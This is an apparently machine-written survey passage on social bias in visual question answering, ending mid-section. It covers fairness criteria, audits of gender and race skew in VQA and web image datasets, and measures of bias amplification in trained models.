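# Reducing Social Bias in Visual Question Answering and Transferring Fairness Methods across Vision-Language Tasks

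## Visual question answering and what it means for an answer to be fair

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a written question about an image, such as "What is the man holding?", usually in a word or two. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) gave the task its standard form and its first large dataset, with about 614,000 questions that crowd workers wrote about 204,721 photographs. The intended users included visually impaired people who want to know what is in front of them. Later work extended the task to medical scans, satellite images and school textbooks.

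Many of the photographs show people, and a model may answer "nurse" for a woman in scrubs and "doctor" for a man in the same scrubs. Gender is a sensitive attribute, meaning a property of a person, like race or age, that should not affect an answer unless the question calls for it. A model shows social bias when its answers, or their accuracy, depend systematically on such an attribute. In *Gender and Racial Bias in Visual Question Answering Datasets*, Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022) cited several studies of social bias in image captioning but found none that explicitly examined it in VQA datasets.

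### How a system produces an answer

Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Question Answering*, describe a typical system as a pipeline. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors (lists of numbers), a question encoder does the same for the words, a fusion step combines the two, and an answer decoder turns the result into an answer. The decoder has two main designs.

One design chooses each answer from a fixed list. Agrawal and colleagues took the 1,000 most frequent answers in their data, which covered 82.67% of all the answers people had given, and trained a network to assign a probability to each and return the most likely one. LXMERT (Tan and Bansal, 2019) is a later and stronger example, built from transformers (networks that weigh every element of their input against the others). An object detector picks out 36 objects in the image. One encoder processes the objects,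 another processes the words, and a third exchanges information between them, so the vector for "carrot" can include information from the image region that shows a carrot. Tan and Bansal pre-trained the model on 9.18 million image-sentence pairs. About a third of the sentences were questions, whose answers were labels from a table of 9,500 candidates.

The other design generates the answer as text. The model in *BLIP* (2022) encodes the image and question together, then passes the result to a decoder trained to write out the answer. The two designs can overlap, because at test time BLIP used its decoder only to rank 3,128 candidate answers.

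Today's large vision-language models (LVLMs) can answer questions without a list of candidate answers. Their builders connect an image encoder to an existing language model, such as Llama or Qwen, through an adapter, a component that converts image features into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains that in BLIP-2, the successor to BLIP, both the image encoder and the language model stay frozen, meaning that training does not change their parameters.

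A model that chooses from a fixed list of answers is easier to check for bias, because an auditor can count how many men and how many women receive the answer "doctor". An LVLM may instead write that the person "appears to work in healthcare, perhaps as a nurse", and somebody must first decide which answer to count that as.

### How an answer is scored

People often disagree about what a picture shows, so Agrawal and colleagues collected ten answers to each question, from ten different workers. A model's answer then scores

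accuracy = min(number of annotators who gave that answer / 3, 1)

The formula gives an answer full marks if at least three annotators gave it, so two different answers can both be fully correct. Before comparing answers, the evaluation code converts them to lower case, changes number words to digits, and removes articles and punctuation. In practice, it also averages the formula over all ten ways of leaving one annotator out, to keep machine scores comparable with human ones. An answer given by three annotators then scores 0.9 instead of 1, because three of the ten cases leave out one of those annotators and lower the score to 2/3. Two matches score 0.6, one scores 0.3, and four or more score 1. By this measure, people who saw the image scored 83.30%, and people who saw only the question scored 40.81%.

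Exact matching suits one-word answers but handles sentences badly. In an example from Huynh and colleagues, a model describes a person as content and possibly enjoying the moment, and exact matching scores this zero because the reference answer is "happy". Newer benchmarks therefore often use a second language model to grade answers, but this costs more and the grader's judgement also needs checking.

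The formula measures agreement with annotators, which also matters for fairness. The original dataset contains questions such as "Is this person expecting company?", which are hard to answer from a photograph. Suppose the question is what job a woman in a plain tunic has, and three of the ten annotators guess "nurse". A model that answers "nurse" scores 90%, whether or not its answer rests on a stereotype.

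### Two problems called "bias"

Much of the VQA literature uses the word "bias" for something that need not involve people, such as a language prior, which is a model's habit of answering from the wording of the question without using the image. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) showed that this habit often produces correct answers. In the original dataset, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". For questions beginning "Do you see a", answering "yes" without reading the rest of the question scored 87%. This is partly because the workers could see the picture when they wrote their questions, and people rarely ask about a clock tower if the picture doesn't show one.

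A model that never received the image scored 48.21% on this data, while the winner of the 2016 VQA challenge, which used the image, scored 60.36%. Goyal and colleagues responded by pairing most questions with a second, similar image that had a different answer. The resulting dataset, VQA v2.0, is still the usual benchmark for models of that generation. The challenge winner, trained on the old data, scored only 54.22% on the new dataset. Later models beat the text-only baseline by a wider margin: LXMERT scored 72.5% on VQA v2.0, against 44.3% for a language-only model, and BLIP reached 78.3%. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) created a harder test by re-splitting the data so that, for example, the most common answer to "what sport" was "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test set. This split became a standard test for methods that counter language priors.

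Newer models still have this problem. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, asked LVLMs to count things in altered versions of familiar images, such as an Adidas-like logo with a fourth stripe, and found an average accuracy of 17.05%. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, report that models shown a three-legged peacock often answer that it has two legs. Adding sixteen worked examples to the prompt raised the accuracy of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL by 27.2 points on images that contradict expectation, but by only 2.9 points on ordinary ones. This suggests that the model could often count the legs even without the examples, but that a learned expectation overrode the count.

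Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, found something similar with a fill-in-the-blank task. In one image, women play soccer on a beach while men play volleyball, and a model completes "Some women are playing" with "volleyball". They tested four models on cases where the model kept a wrong guess from the text despite the image. In 64 to 93% of these cases, the models confirmed when asked directly that the right thing was in the image, but they rejected false pairings, such as women with volleyball, in only 16 to 30%.

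None of this is social bias yet. The volleyball error would become social bias if the model made it for women but not for men in the same position. Hirota and colleagues argue that the two problems are connected, because a model that repeats the statistics of its training questions will also repeat the sexist or racist ones. In VQA v2.0, for example, the answer "skateboarding" occurs 835 times for questions about men and 60 times for questions about women. But fixing one problem does not automatically fix the other. A model that ignores the image completely will answer "What is this person's job?" the same way for everyone. It relies entirely on the language prior, yet it shows no gender bias on that question. Training it to use the image also gives it access to the person's gender.

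### Three requirements

*Debiasing Methods for Fairer Neural Models in Vision and Language Research* (Parraga, More and colleagues, 2022) lists about a dozen definitions of fairness from the wider literature, and three of them cover most of what VQA researchers measure. In the notation used below, Z is the sensitive attribute (here "man" or "woman"), A is the correct answer, and Â is the model's answer to a question Q about an image I.

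Equal accuracy asks that the model be right equally often for both groups:

P(Â = A | Z = man) = P(Â = A | Z = woman)

The VQA formula allows an answer to be partly right, so the average score replaces the probability. The accuracy gap is the difference between the two sides.

Independence asks that each answer be equally common in both groups:

P(Â = a | Z = man) = P(Â = a | Z = woman), for every answer a

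The general literature calls this demographic parity, and the answer disparity is how far a model departs from it. The formula does not use the correct answer, so the measure can be applied to unlabelled images, but a model answering at random would also pass.

Counterfactual invariance concerns single images instead of groups. It asks that the answer stay the same when only the attribute changes:

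Â(I, Q) = Â(I′, Q)

Here I and I′ are a counterfactual image pair, two images meant to differ only in a sensitive attribute of the person shown. If the question says "the man", that word has to change too. For a model that samples its answers at random, the comparison is between the probabilities of each answer. Parraga and colleagues note that features which depend on the attribute should change along with it, but it is not obvious which features of a photograph those are. Someone has to decide whether to change the person's hair or clothes, for example, and the measured bias will depend on that decision.

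Independence and counterfactual invariance make sense only for questions whose answers should not depend on the attribute. "Is this a man or a woman?" should get different answers for men and women, and "How old is the girl?" should get different answers for a toddler and a teenager. Parraga and colleagues give a more serious example, which is that ethnicity can matter to a medical diagnosis when genetic predisposition plays a part. Equal accuracy is still a reasonable requirement for such questions, but the other two criteria would penalise correct answers. Evaluators therefore need to decide first which questions should depend on the attribute, and some will be hard to classify.

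### A worked example: doctors and nurses

Suppose a test set has images of 100 men and 100 women. Half of each group are doctors and half are nurses, and each image has enough evidence, such as a name badge, to tell which. The question is always "What is this person's job?" A model answers as follows.

| People shown | Answered "doctor" | Answered "nurse" | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 male doctors | 50 | 0 | 50 |
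| 50 male nurses | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| 50 female doctors | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| 50 female nurses | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The model is right about 50 + 20 = 70 of the men and 20 + 50 = 70 of the women. Accuracy is 70% for both groups, so equal accuracy holds.

The model badly violates independence, answering "doctor" for 50 + 30 = 80 of the men and 20 + 0 = 20 of the women, an answer disparity of 60 percentage points. Accuracy is the same for both groups because the model makes the same number of errors on each, but it errs only by calling male nurses doctors and female doctors nurses. It recognises all of the male doctors and only 40% of the female ones. It therefore also fails a related criterion, equality of odds, which requires the model to give each answer at the same rate for men and women who have the same job.

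Whether the table shows a failure of counterfactual invariance depends on where the photographs came from. If each woman's picture is an edited copy of a man's, it does. The model answered "doctor" for all 50 male doctors but for only 20 of their female copies, so 30 answers changed. It also answered "doctor" for 30 male nurses but for none of their female copies, so another 30 changed, for a total of 60 out of 100 pairs. If the photographs are unrelated, the table is not enough to tell whether invariance fails. The men may have happened to stand in consulting rooms and the women on wards, and the model may have based its answers on the room. Such a model could pass a counterfactual test and still answer "doctor" for 80 men and only 20 women.

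A model can also satisfy all three requirements and still be useless. If it answers "doctor" every time, it is right for 50% of each group, shows no answer disparity, and never changes its answer when the gender changes. Fairness scores should therefore be reported with overall accuracy.

If the test set is changed so that 80 of the 100 men and 20 of the 100 women really are doctors, a model that makes no mistakes will answer "doctor" for 80% of the men and 20% of the women, the same figures as the biased model above. Independence fails by the same 60 points, but now a model can satisfy it only by giving some wrong answers. Parraga and colleagues work through the same conflict with university admissions. There are 30 places, 70 applicants from a privileged group, of whom 40 have the required grades, and 30 from a marginalised group, of whom 12 do. Admitting 21 and 9 gives both groups a 30%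 acceptance rate, but even if everyone admitted is qualified, only 53% of the qualified privileged applicants get in, compared with 75% of the qualified marginalised applicants. Admitting 23 and 7 gives qualified applicants in both groups about a 58% chance, but the acceptance rates are then 33% and 23%. It also preserves the effects of whatever history produced the difference in grades.

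## Gender and race in the training questions and images

Hirota and colleagues audited five VQA datasets to find out which answers and topics they link to men, women and people of different races. Crowd workers wrote the questions in Visual Genome, Visual7W, VQA v2.0 and OK-VQA. The OK-VQA questions require outside knowledge, such as facts from Wikipedia. A program generated the questions in GQA by filling templates from scene graphs, which list the objects in an image and the relations between them.

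### Twice as many questions about men

The researchers sorted the questions by gender using two word lists. One includes "woman", "she", "waitress" and "pregnant", and the other includes "man", "he", "dude" and "cowboy". If a question had words from only one list, they counted it as about that gender, and they set aside the rest. For race, they took every question containing the word "race" or "ethnicity". The last column below shows their counts divided by the size of each dataset.

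| Dataset | Questions about men | Questions about women | Ratio | Racial questions | Racial questions per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Genome | 111,286 | 56,013 | 2.0 | 619 | 36 |
| Visual7W | 10,641 | 5,030 | 2.1 | 74 | 23 |
| VQA v2.0 | 64,990 | 31,690 | 2.1 | 799 | 121 |
| GQA (a random fifth) | 296,242 | 178,518 | 1.7 | 85 | 2 |
| OK-VQA | 868 | 443 | 2.0 | 30 | 214 |

Only 14.7% of the questions in VQA v2.0 contain words from exactly one of the gendered word lists. A question like "What is this person's job?" isn't counted even when the photograph shows a woman. The counts therefore describe how people wrote about men and women, based on the gender the writer perceived.

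### Skewed answers and the bias score

Seven of the twenty most common answers about men in VQA v2.0 concern sports, including "frisbee", "baseball" and "surfing". For women, the only sport in the top twenty is "tennis", while "pink", "purple", "blonde" and "umbrella" are much more frequent than they are for men. (The authors left out numbers and yes/no answers.)

Raw counts overstate the link between an answer and men, because there are twice as many questions about men to begin with. Hirota and colleagues corrected for this by adapting a bias score from earlier work:

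BS = c(a, men) / (c(a, men) + r × c(a, women))

Here c(a, men) is the number of times answer a occurs with questions about men, c(a, women) is the same count for women, and r is the number of questions about men divided by the number about women. Multiplying by r scales the women's count up to what it would be if both groups had the same number of questions. The score is 0.5 for a neutral answer, 1 for an answer that occurs only for men, and 0 for an answer that occurs only for women.

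The answer "skateboarding" occurs 835 times for men and 60 times for women. Since r is 64,990 / 31,690, or about 2.05, the score is 835 / (835 + 2.05 × 60) = 835 / 958, or about 0.87. Without the correction it would be 0.93. The answer occurs about 12.8 times per 1,000 questions about men and 1.9 times per 1,000 about women. "Blonde" is about four times as common per question about women, so its score is about 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2.

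Sports dominate the answers most strongly linked to men in VQA v2.0. No sport is strongly linked to women, but "wine", "knife" and "cake" are. GQA has a similar pattern, with "skating" and "surfing" linked to men and "umbrella", "sofa" and "posing" linked to women.

The authors say that the scores would be flat in a dataset free of bias, which is a demanding standard. If most of the skateboarders in the photographs are men, "skateboarding" is the correct answer to most of those questions, and the score can't be used to tell an accurate record of the pictures from a stereotype. The authors also point out that the true gender ratio among snowboarders, for example, is hard to know. Their more practical worry is that a model can learn a shortcut from such data and then fail on rare combinations, such as a woman on a snowboard.

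They also applied the score to the ten question categories of OK-VQA. Science and technology leaned most towards men, followed by vehicles and sports. A category combining geography, history, language and culture leaned towards women, as did weather and cooking. This is weaker evidence, since OK-VQA has only 443 questions about women, an average of 44 per category.

### Why stereotypes gather where the image gives no answer

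Hirota and colleagues also read more than 300 samples from each dataset, looking for sexist or otherwise harmful ones. In VQA v2.0 they found the question "What are these women talking about?", with the answers "men", "hair", "shopping", "food" and "unknown". A photograph can't show the topic of a conversation, so the workers who answered had little to base their answers on except their ideas about women. Another question is about what a man is looking at, which is out of view, and the answers include "girl" and "woman". Visual Genome includes the question "Why is the woman surfing?", with the answer "to burn off calories".

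In VQA v2.0 such guesses become the reference answers, so the accuracy formula rewards a model that repeats them.

How often this happens seems to depend on the annotation procedure. For VQA v2.0 and OK-VQA, one worker wrote each question and other workers answered it. This captures the variety of reasonable answers, but the writer never has to answer the question and can easily ask something nobody could know. Visual Genome workers were told to avoid speculative questions, but no later step removed the ones they wrote anyway. Visual7W workers received similar instructions, and other workers then checked whether an average person could answer each question from the image. In GQA, every answer comes from the scene graph and so refers to something marked in the image.

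The authors found stereotyped samples in the first three datasets and none in Visual7W or GQA, though they note that the answers in those two are less varied. But a few hundred samples can't rule out a rare problem. Even if the samples were random, finding none in 300 would be compatible with a rate of up to about 1%, or several thousand of the gendered questions in the GQA subset.

Checking questions also does not correct the skewed counts. Visual7W has 2.1 questions about men for every question about women, and its answers about men lean towards sports.

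### Questions about race

The paper describes Visual Genome, VQA v2.0 and OK-VQA as having a high share of racial questions, and gives Visual Genome's share as 0.43%. But 619 racial questions out of 1.7 million is about 0.04%, much closer to Visual7W's share than to VQA v2.0's. Racial questions are rare in every dataset, so most of the analysis relies on the 799 in VQA v2.0. Some of those are not about people, and the answer "horse" had to be removed because it usually came from questions about horse races.

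"White" or "Caucasian" occurs 3.45 times as often as "Black" or "African" in the remaining answers. Among the nationalities annotators gave alongside these racial terms, American was the most common for both "Black" or "African", at about 65%, and "White" or "Caucasian", at 33%. For "Asian" or "Oriental", 42% of the nationality answers were Chinese, 13% Japanese and 12% Indian. Hirota and colleagues attribute this to annotation from a US point of view.

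That explanation is plausible, but the 65% is partly due to vocabulary. The figure includes "African American" as an American nationality, but Americans also commonly use the term for a Black person, so an annotator who used it may not have meant to indicate nationality.

Some individual samples show worse bias than the statistics do. In one, the question is why a girl's skin is "so dark", as if lighter skin were the norm. In another, the reference answer is "White" although only the person's fingertips are visible.

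The authors conclude that VQA datasets should discourage questions about race. They argue that racial categories have no fixed boundaries and depend on the background of the person applying them. They also argue that a picture rarely shows enough to identify someone's race, ethnicity or nationality, so the answers will tend to be stereotypes. Discouraging these questions has a drawback for visually impaired people, who are among the intended users of VQA. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) cites earlier research in which blind and low-vision people wanted racial descriptions in some contexts. A dataset could exclude guesses about ethnicity and still include questions about visible features such as skin tone, but that would meet only some of these requests.

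### Proposed remedies

Removing harmful samples by hand would be best, according to Hirota and colleagues, but too expensive for large datasets. They propose three cheaper measures:

- Train a model to recognise questions that the image cannot answer, and use it to screen samples before people check them.
- Add ethical guidance to the annotators' instructions, which VQA projects do not usually provide.
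- Set up a platform where users of a dataset can report harmful samples for its developers to review.

The paper does not test any of these. Its findings best support the first, since the stereotyped samples are concentrated in questions that the image can't answer. That approach would miss a sexist question that the image does answer, and it needs labelled examples of unanswerable questions for training.

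To address the skewed counts, they recommend more diverse data and training methods that account for the skew. They do not expect balancing alone to be enough, because models can amplify bias even when the training data is balanced.

### The photographs behind the questions

The five datasets all draw images from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a widely used collection of everyday photographs. Zhao and colleagues had crowd workers label the perceived gender and skin colour of 28,315 people in 15,762 images from COCO's 2014 validation set. Three workers judged each person, rating skin colour on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which the researchers then divided into lighter (1 to 3) and darker (4 to 6).

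Men made up 47.4% of the people in the photographs and women 23.7%, with most of the rest too unclear to label. This ratio of 2.0 is almost the same as the 2.1 for questions in VQA v2.0, so the question writers seem to have asked about men and women in roughly the proportions they saw. This part of the skew therefore probably began with the choice of photographs. The annotators supplied answers like "shopping" themselves, so the photographs don't explain those.

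The imbalance in skin colour was larger. Lighter-skinned people were 61.0% of the total and darker-skinned people 8.1%, a ratio of 7.5. The ratio was 9.2 when counted by image. Darker-skinned women appeared in 226 images, or 1.4%, which leaves very little data for measuring an accuracy gap for that group.

Racial answers in VQA v2.0 refer to white people 3.45 times as often as Black people. The ratio of lighter-skinned to darker-skinned people in COCO is higher, though the categories don't match exactly. One possible reason for the difference is that annotators mention race more readily when a person is not white. Zhao and colleagues found this in COCO's captions, where they estimate that annotators used racial terms for 0.54% of people who appeared Black and 0.03% of people who appeared white.

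### Web-scale image-text data

Today's LVLMs learn from far more images than COCO contains. Many use an image encoder from a model such as CLIP, which maps images and text into one vector space. Developers train these encoders on hundreds of millions of web images, each paired with its alt text.

*Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023), an early audit, covered part of Google Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million web images. Crowd workers labelled 35,347 image regions that each showed a person. The audit concluded that the set was more unbalanced than COCO, because the gap between men and women was 28.5 percentage points, compared with 23.7 in COCO. That conclusion depends on the measure, because far more people in COCO have no gender label, which shrinks its gap in points. As a ratio, the web data is slightly more balanced, with 1.8 men per woman compared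 with 2.0 in COCO. The web data is also more balanced by skin colour when measured as a ratio, with about 5 lighter-skinned people per darker-skinned person compared with 7.5 in COCO.

The labelled activities look similar to those in the VQA answers. Workers labelled 26.9% of the men and 5.1% of the women as doing sports, and 21% of the men and 42.8% of the women as posing.

Two newer audits cover LAION, a family of open datasets used to train CLIP models and image generators. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labelled nearly 200 million people in that dataset with a classifier trained on images where three vision-language models had agreed on the label. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026) sampled about a million links from the larger LAION-5B, fewer than half of which still worked, and analysed 79,902 faces with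 two existing classifiers, FairFace and DeepFace.

| Images | Who or what assigned gender | Men per woman |
|---|---|---|
| COCO validation set | Crowd workers | 2.0 |
| Google Conceptual Captions | Crowd workers | 1.8 |
| LAION-400M | Classifier, whole person | 1.2 |
| LAION-5B sample | FairFace, face only | 1.3 to 1.6 |
| LAION-5B sample | DeepFace, face only | over 2.3 |

Every row has more men than women, but the size of the imbalance is uncertain. FairFace classified 57 to 61% of the faces in the LAION-5B sample as male, while DeepFace classified more than 70% of the same faces as male. The sampling error is about half a percentage point, so nearly all of this difference comes from the classifiers. Estimates of race are even less certain. Girrbach and colleagues could not assign a race or ethnicity to more than half of the people in LAION-400M. White people made up about 28% of the total,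 four times the share of the next largest group.

Some groups are also overrepresented in images whose captions mention crime. Girrbach and colleagues searched the captions for 63 crime-related words and compared the people in the matching images with those in the whole dataset. The share of men was 57% higher, that of Black people 51% higher and that of Middle Eastern people 206% higher, while the share of white people was 22% lower. A keyword search doesn't separate suspects from victims or police officers, but a model trained on these image-caption pairs still learns from the association.

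They also tested how closely models follow such associations. For each of 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they selected images that had the word in their captions and showed only men or only women, then calculated the share of women. They also measured how much more similar CLIP's vector for the word was to images of women than to images of men. In a straight-line fit, the share of women explained 57 to 71% of the variation in this difference between categories, depending on the test images. Results for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, were similar.

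This is good evidence that gender associations in the data carry over into the encoder. The fit is a correlation across words, so it doesn't show that rebalancing the data would remove 57 to 71% of the bias. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the category words occurred with images of non-white people. The study did not test answers to questions.

Developers often filter training data by keeping only the pairs whose image and text an existing CLIP model scores as similar, which can widen the gaps. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) applied this filter to 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, the raw material for the DataComp-1B dataset, and kept the top 30%. In a subsample of about 11,000 images with a single face, there were 42.1% more male than female faces before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. A second labelling method gave a smaller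 increase, from about 26% to 39%. The filter also removed captions mentioning LGBTQ+ identities at higher rates than those mentioning other groups.

Ghate, Slaughter and Wilson (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, compared 131 CLIP models and found that the choice of training dataset predicted a model's bias better than any other design choice they examined. Datasets filtered with sophisticated methods to improve performance tended to produce more biased models.

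The VQA data has a US-centred view, and large image-caption datasets are also geographically concentrated. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) reports that in three of them, including DataComp-1B, 15 countries account for over 70% of the captions with an identifiable location.

All of these audits depend on open data. OpenAI never released the 400 million image-text pairs it used to train the original CLIP, so outside researchers can study only the open datasets built to resemble them.

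### Instruction data

Developers join an image encoder to a language model, then train the combination on instruction data, which pairs questions and requests with suitable responses. This data still includes the older VQA datasets. *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) combines more than 200 public sources into an open training set of 24 million samples. The set includes about 444,000 questions from VQA v2.0 and 70,000 from Visual7W, together roughly 0.6% of its 89 million question-and-response turns.

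Wiedmann and colleagues used AI models to rate every turn from 1 to 5 on formatting, relevance, dependence on the image, and how well the image supports answering the question. The last rating resembles the automatic screening that Hirota and colleagues proposed, and the category that contains VQA v2.0 scored low on it. But removing low-rated turns generally did not improve benchmark results, so Wiedmann and colleagues released the data unfiltered. None of the four ratings covers who appears in the images or how the text describes them, and the gender and race of the people in this mixture remain largely unmeasured.

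Models now write much of the instruction data, which could add stereotypes that the original captions lacked. The closest evidence comes from captioning. In *From Descriptive Richness to Bias*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2024) found more gender bias in captions that language models had made more detailed than in standard captions. Models trained on the detailed captions amplified gender bias by an average of 30.9%. It is not yet known whether generated questions and answers have the same effect on VQA.

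## How trained models link people to stereotyped answers

A model trained on skewed data could copy, weaken or exaggerate the skew. It amplifies the bias if, for example, its answers link men to "skateboarding" more strongly than VQA v2.0 does.

### Two directions of amplification

An influential early measure came from a 2017 study of image classifiers that predicted both the objects in a picture and the person's gender. Among COCO images with a keyboard, 70% showed men, but among the images the model labelled "keyboard", it labelled 83% as showing men. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, traced the problem to the gender predictions, because the model labelled 78% of the people in real keyboard images as men. It did not predict keyboards too often for men. It predicted them in 0.20% of men's images, below the true 0.32%.

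They therefore measure two directions separately. In the attribute-to-task direction, the person's gender changes the answer, as when a model answers "nurse" because the person is a woman. In the task-to-attribute direction, the object or activity changes the gender the model assigns, as when it calls a snowboarder a man because of the snowboard. With Z for the sensitive attribute, A for the correct answer, and Ẑ and Â for the model's predictions of each, the measure is

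BiasAmp = average over all pairs (z, a) of s(z, a) × Δ(z, a)

Attribute to task: Δ(z, a) = P(Â = a | Z = z) − P(A = a | Z = z)

Task to attribute: Δ(z, a) = P(Ẑ = z | A = a) − P(Z = z | A = a)

The sign s(z, a) is +1 if the group and the answer occur together more often than they would by chance, meaning that P(Z = z, A = a) > P(Z = z) × P(A = a), and −1 otherwise. A positive result therefore means the model has strengthened the links in the data.

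Comparing with chance corrects another flaw in the older measure. Men appear in about 70% of all the images used but only 56% of the COCO images with ovens, so ovens are linked to women. The older measure treated ovens as linked to men because men appear in more than half of the oven images.

Wang and Russakovsky illustrate the idea with a dataset of 40 women, 30 of whom are painting, and 40 men, 10 of whom are painting. Suppose a model answers that 36 of the women and 6 of the men are painting. For women, Δ = 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15 and s = +1, so their product is +0.15. For men, Δ = 0.15 − 0.25 = −0.10 and s = −1, so their product is +0.10. The attribute-to-task amplification is the average of the two products, 0.125. Now suppose the model also guesses the gender of the 40 people who are painting, and guesses "woman" for 34 of them when 30 are women. Then Δ is 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10 for women and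 −0.10 for men, and the task-to-attribute amplification is 0.10.

The two directions can move apart. When Wang and Russakovsky trained a classifier on COCO images with the people masked out, attribute-to-task amplification fell from 0.001 to −0.005, but task-to-attribute amplification rose from 0.027 to 0.049. The classifier could no longer see the person, so it relied more on the objects to guess the gender. (A different approach to amplification uses leakage, or how well a separate classifier can recover the attribute from a model's outputs.)

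### Why a score of zero does not mean an unbiased model

A model that makes no mistakes has zero amplification on any data, including the earlier test set in which most of the men were doctors and most of the women were nurses. This is reasonable if the labels are true, but some VQA labels are stereotypes. A model that answers "shopping" to "What are these women talking about?" as often as the annotators did also has zero amplification.

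Wang and Russakovsky give the more serious example of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Its amplification between two racial groups was close to zero at almost every threshold for "high risk". But at all realistic thresholds, the groups differed widely in how often the tool gave that label to people who did not reoffend.

A score of zero can also hide errors that cancel out. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2022) point out in *Men Also Do Laundry* that existing measures add positive and negative scores together, which can make a model falsely appear to amplify little or no bias. For example, if a model exaggerates the link between men and skateboarding and weakens the link between men and surfing by the same amount, the average is zero. Reporting each pair separately keeps both errors visible.

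The formula can also miss bias when the data is balanced. In the original version of that test set, half the men and half the women were doctors, but the model answered "doctor" for 80% of the men and 20% of the women. No pair occurs more often than chance in this data, so the formula subtracts Δ for every pair. Δ for "doctor" is +0.3 for men and −0.3 for women, so the two cancel, as do the values for "nurse". The amplification is therefore zero, even though the model's rate of answering "doctor" differs by 60 points between men and women.

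*Making Bias Amplification in Balanced Datasets Directional and Interpretable* (2024) describes how a model could learn a bias from balanced data. Suppose half of the cooking images show women, but most of the women wear hairnets and most of the men don't. If nobody labelled the hairnets, the data looks balanced, but the model can still learn to connect hairnets, cooking and women.

The score also depends on what counts as the correct link. Wang and Russakovsky tested a language model that filled in pronouns and occupations in sentences, a task with no correct answers. For the same outputs, the model's task-to-attribute amplification was 0.137 when they assumed that "he" and "she" should be equally common in every occupation, and −0.125 when they used US labour statistics instead.

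### Do VQA models amplify the bias in their data?

Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*, applied the attribute-to-task measure to LXMERT, BLIP and a similar model, ALBEF. They used questions about people from VQA v2.0 and GQA, excluded numbers and yes/no answers, and kept 165 possible answers for VQA v2.0 and 214 for GQA. Overall, every model weakened the gender bias in the data.

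This counts against the common assumption that trained models always amplify the skew in their data, but a score can also be negative because a model underuses an answer. Suppose a model gives the answer "skateboarding" half as often as it should for both men and women. The rate per 1,000 questions falls from 12.8 to 6.4 for men and from 1.9 to 0.95 for women. The answer is still almost seven times as common for men, but the amplification is negative because the difference between the two rates has shrunk. Models often underuse rare answers, so this may explain part of the result. Cabello and colleagues also note that a score of zero would not mean the predictions were unbiased.

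### An association test for VQA

Another way to look for stereotypes is to ask questions that a photograph can't answer. Ruggeri and Nozza (2023), in *A Multi-dimensional study on Bias in Vision-Language models*, asked VQA models questions such as "Does this person like algebra?" about close-up photographs of faces. They adapted the Word Embedding Association Test, which measures whether the vectors for one set of words are closer to, say, "career" words or "family" words. For an image x and two opposing sets of concepts, C and D, their version calculates

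s(x) = average over c in C of P(yes | c, x) − average over d in D of P(yes | d, x)

If a model gives "yes" an average probability of 0.7 for mathematics and 0.5 for the arts, s(x) is 0.2. To get a bias score for gender, Ruggeri and Nozza average s(x) over all images of men and take the absolute value, do the same for women, and then average the two results. They do this for each of four pairs of concepts: pleasant and unpleasant things, mathematics and arts, career and family, and mental and physical disease. The scores for ethnicity (five groups) and age (five ranges) work the same way.

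They tested four models trained for VQA, using 24,000 combinations of images and questions. The table shows the scores as percentages.

| Model | Gender | Ethnicity | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 51.5 | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| OFA | 12.6 | 12.6 | 15.0 |
| ViLT | 9.5 | 9.0 | 12.1 |
| NLX-GPT | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

Ruggeri and Nozza conclude that BLIP is the most biased model, but the formula doesn't support this because it doesn't compare groups. A model that answers "yes" with probability 0.9 for mathematics and 0.4 for the arts, whoever is in the photograph, scores 50% on that pair even though it treats everyone identically.

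BLIP's equal scores for gender, ethnicity and age suggest that it leaned towards the same concept in each pair for every group, though perhaps by different amounts. The same images make up the gender, ethnicity and age groups, in equal numbers, so the three scores must match if a model leans the same way for every group on each pair. A score rises when the model leans the opposite way for some groups, because the absolute values stop those groups from cancelling out. The higher age scores for OFA and ViLT are better evidence that the answers depended on the person, since these models must have leaned in opposite directions for some age groups.

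On average, the models in the study linked men to careers and women to family, which matches the stereotype, but they also linked men to the arts and women to mathematics, which is the opposite of the stereotype. The ethnic group most associated with unpleasant things was non-white in all four models. But four of the five ethnic groups were non-white, so this would happen about 41% of the time by chance if the models were independent. The result for age is stronger. The age group most associated with unpleasant things was 65 and over in three models and 55 to 64 in the other, and the chance of it being one of the two oldest groups in all four models is under 3%.

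### How images and text each contribute

A question such as "What is the man holding?" gives a model the person's gender twice, once in the wording and once in the image. Srinivasan and Bisk (2021), in *Worst of Both Worlds*, made an early attempt to separate these effects. They studied VL-BERT, which extends the language model BERT to process images, and had it fill in the blank in captions such as "The man is drinking ___". For an object E, such as beer, and a gender g, the association score is

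S(E, g) = ln( P(E | g) / P(E | neutral) )

To measure the effect of the text, they kept the image the same and compared captions that used "man" or "woman" with captions that used "person". To measure the effect of the image, they used "person" in the caption and compared images of men or women with no image at all. They also compared VL-BERT with BERT, without images, to measure what training on image-text pairs had changed. The bias is S(E, woman) − S(E, man), so a positive value means the model links the object more strongly to women than to men.

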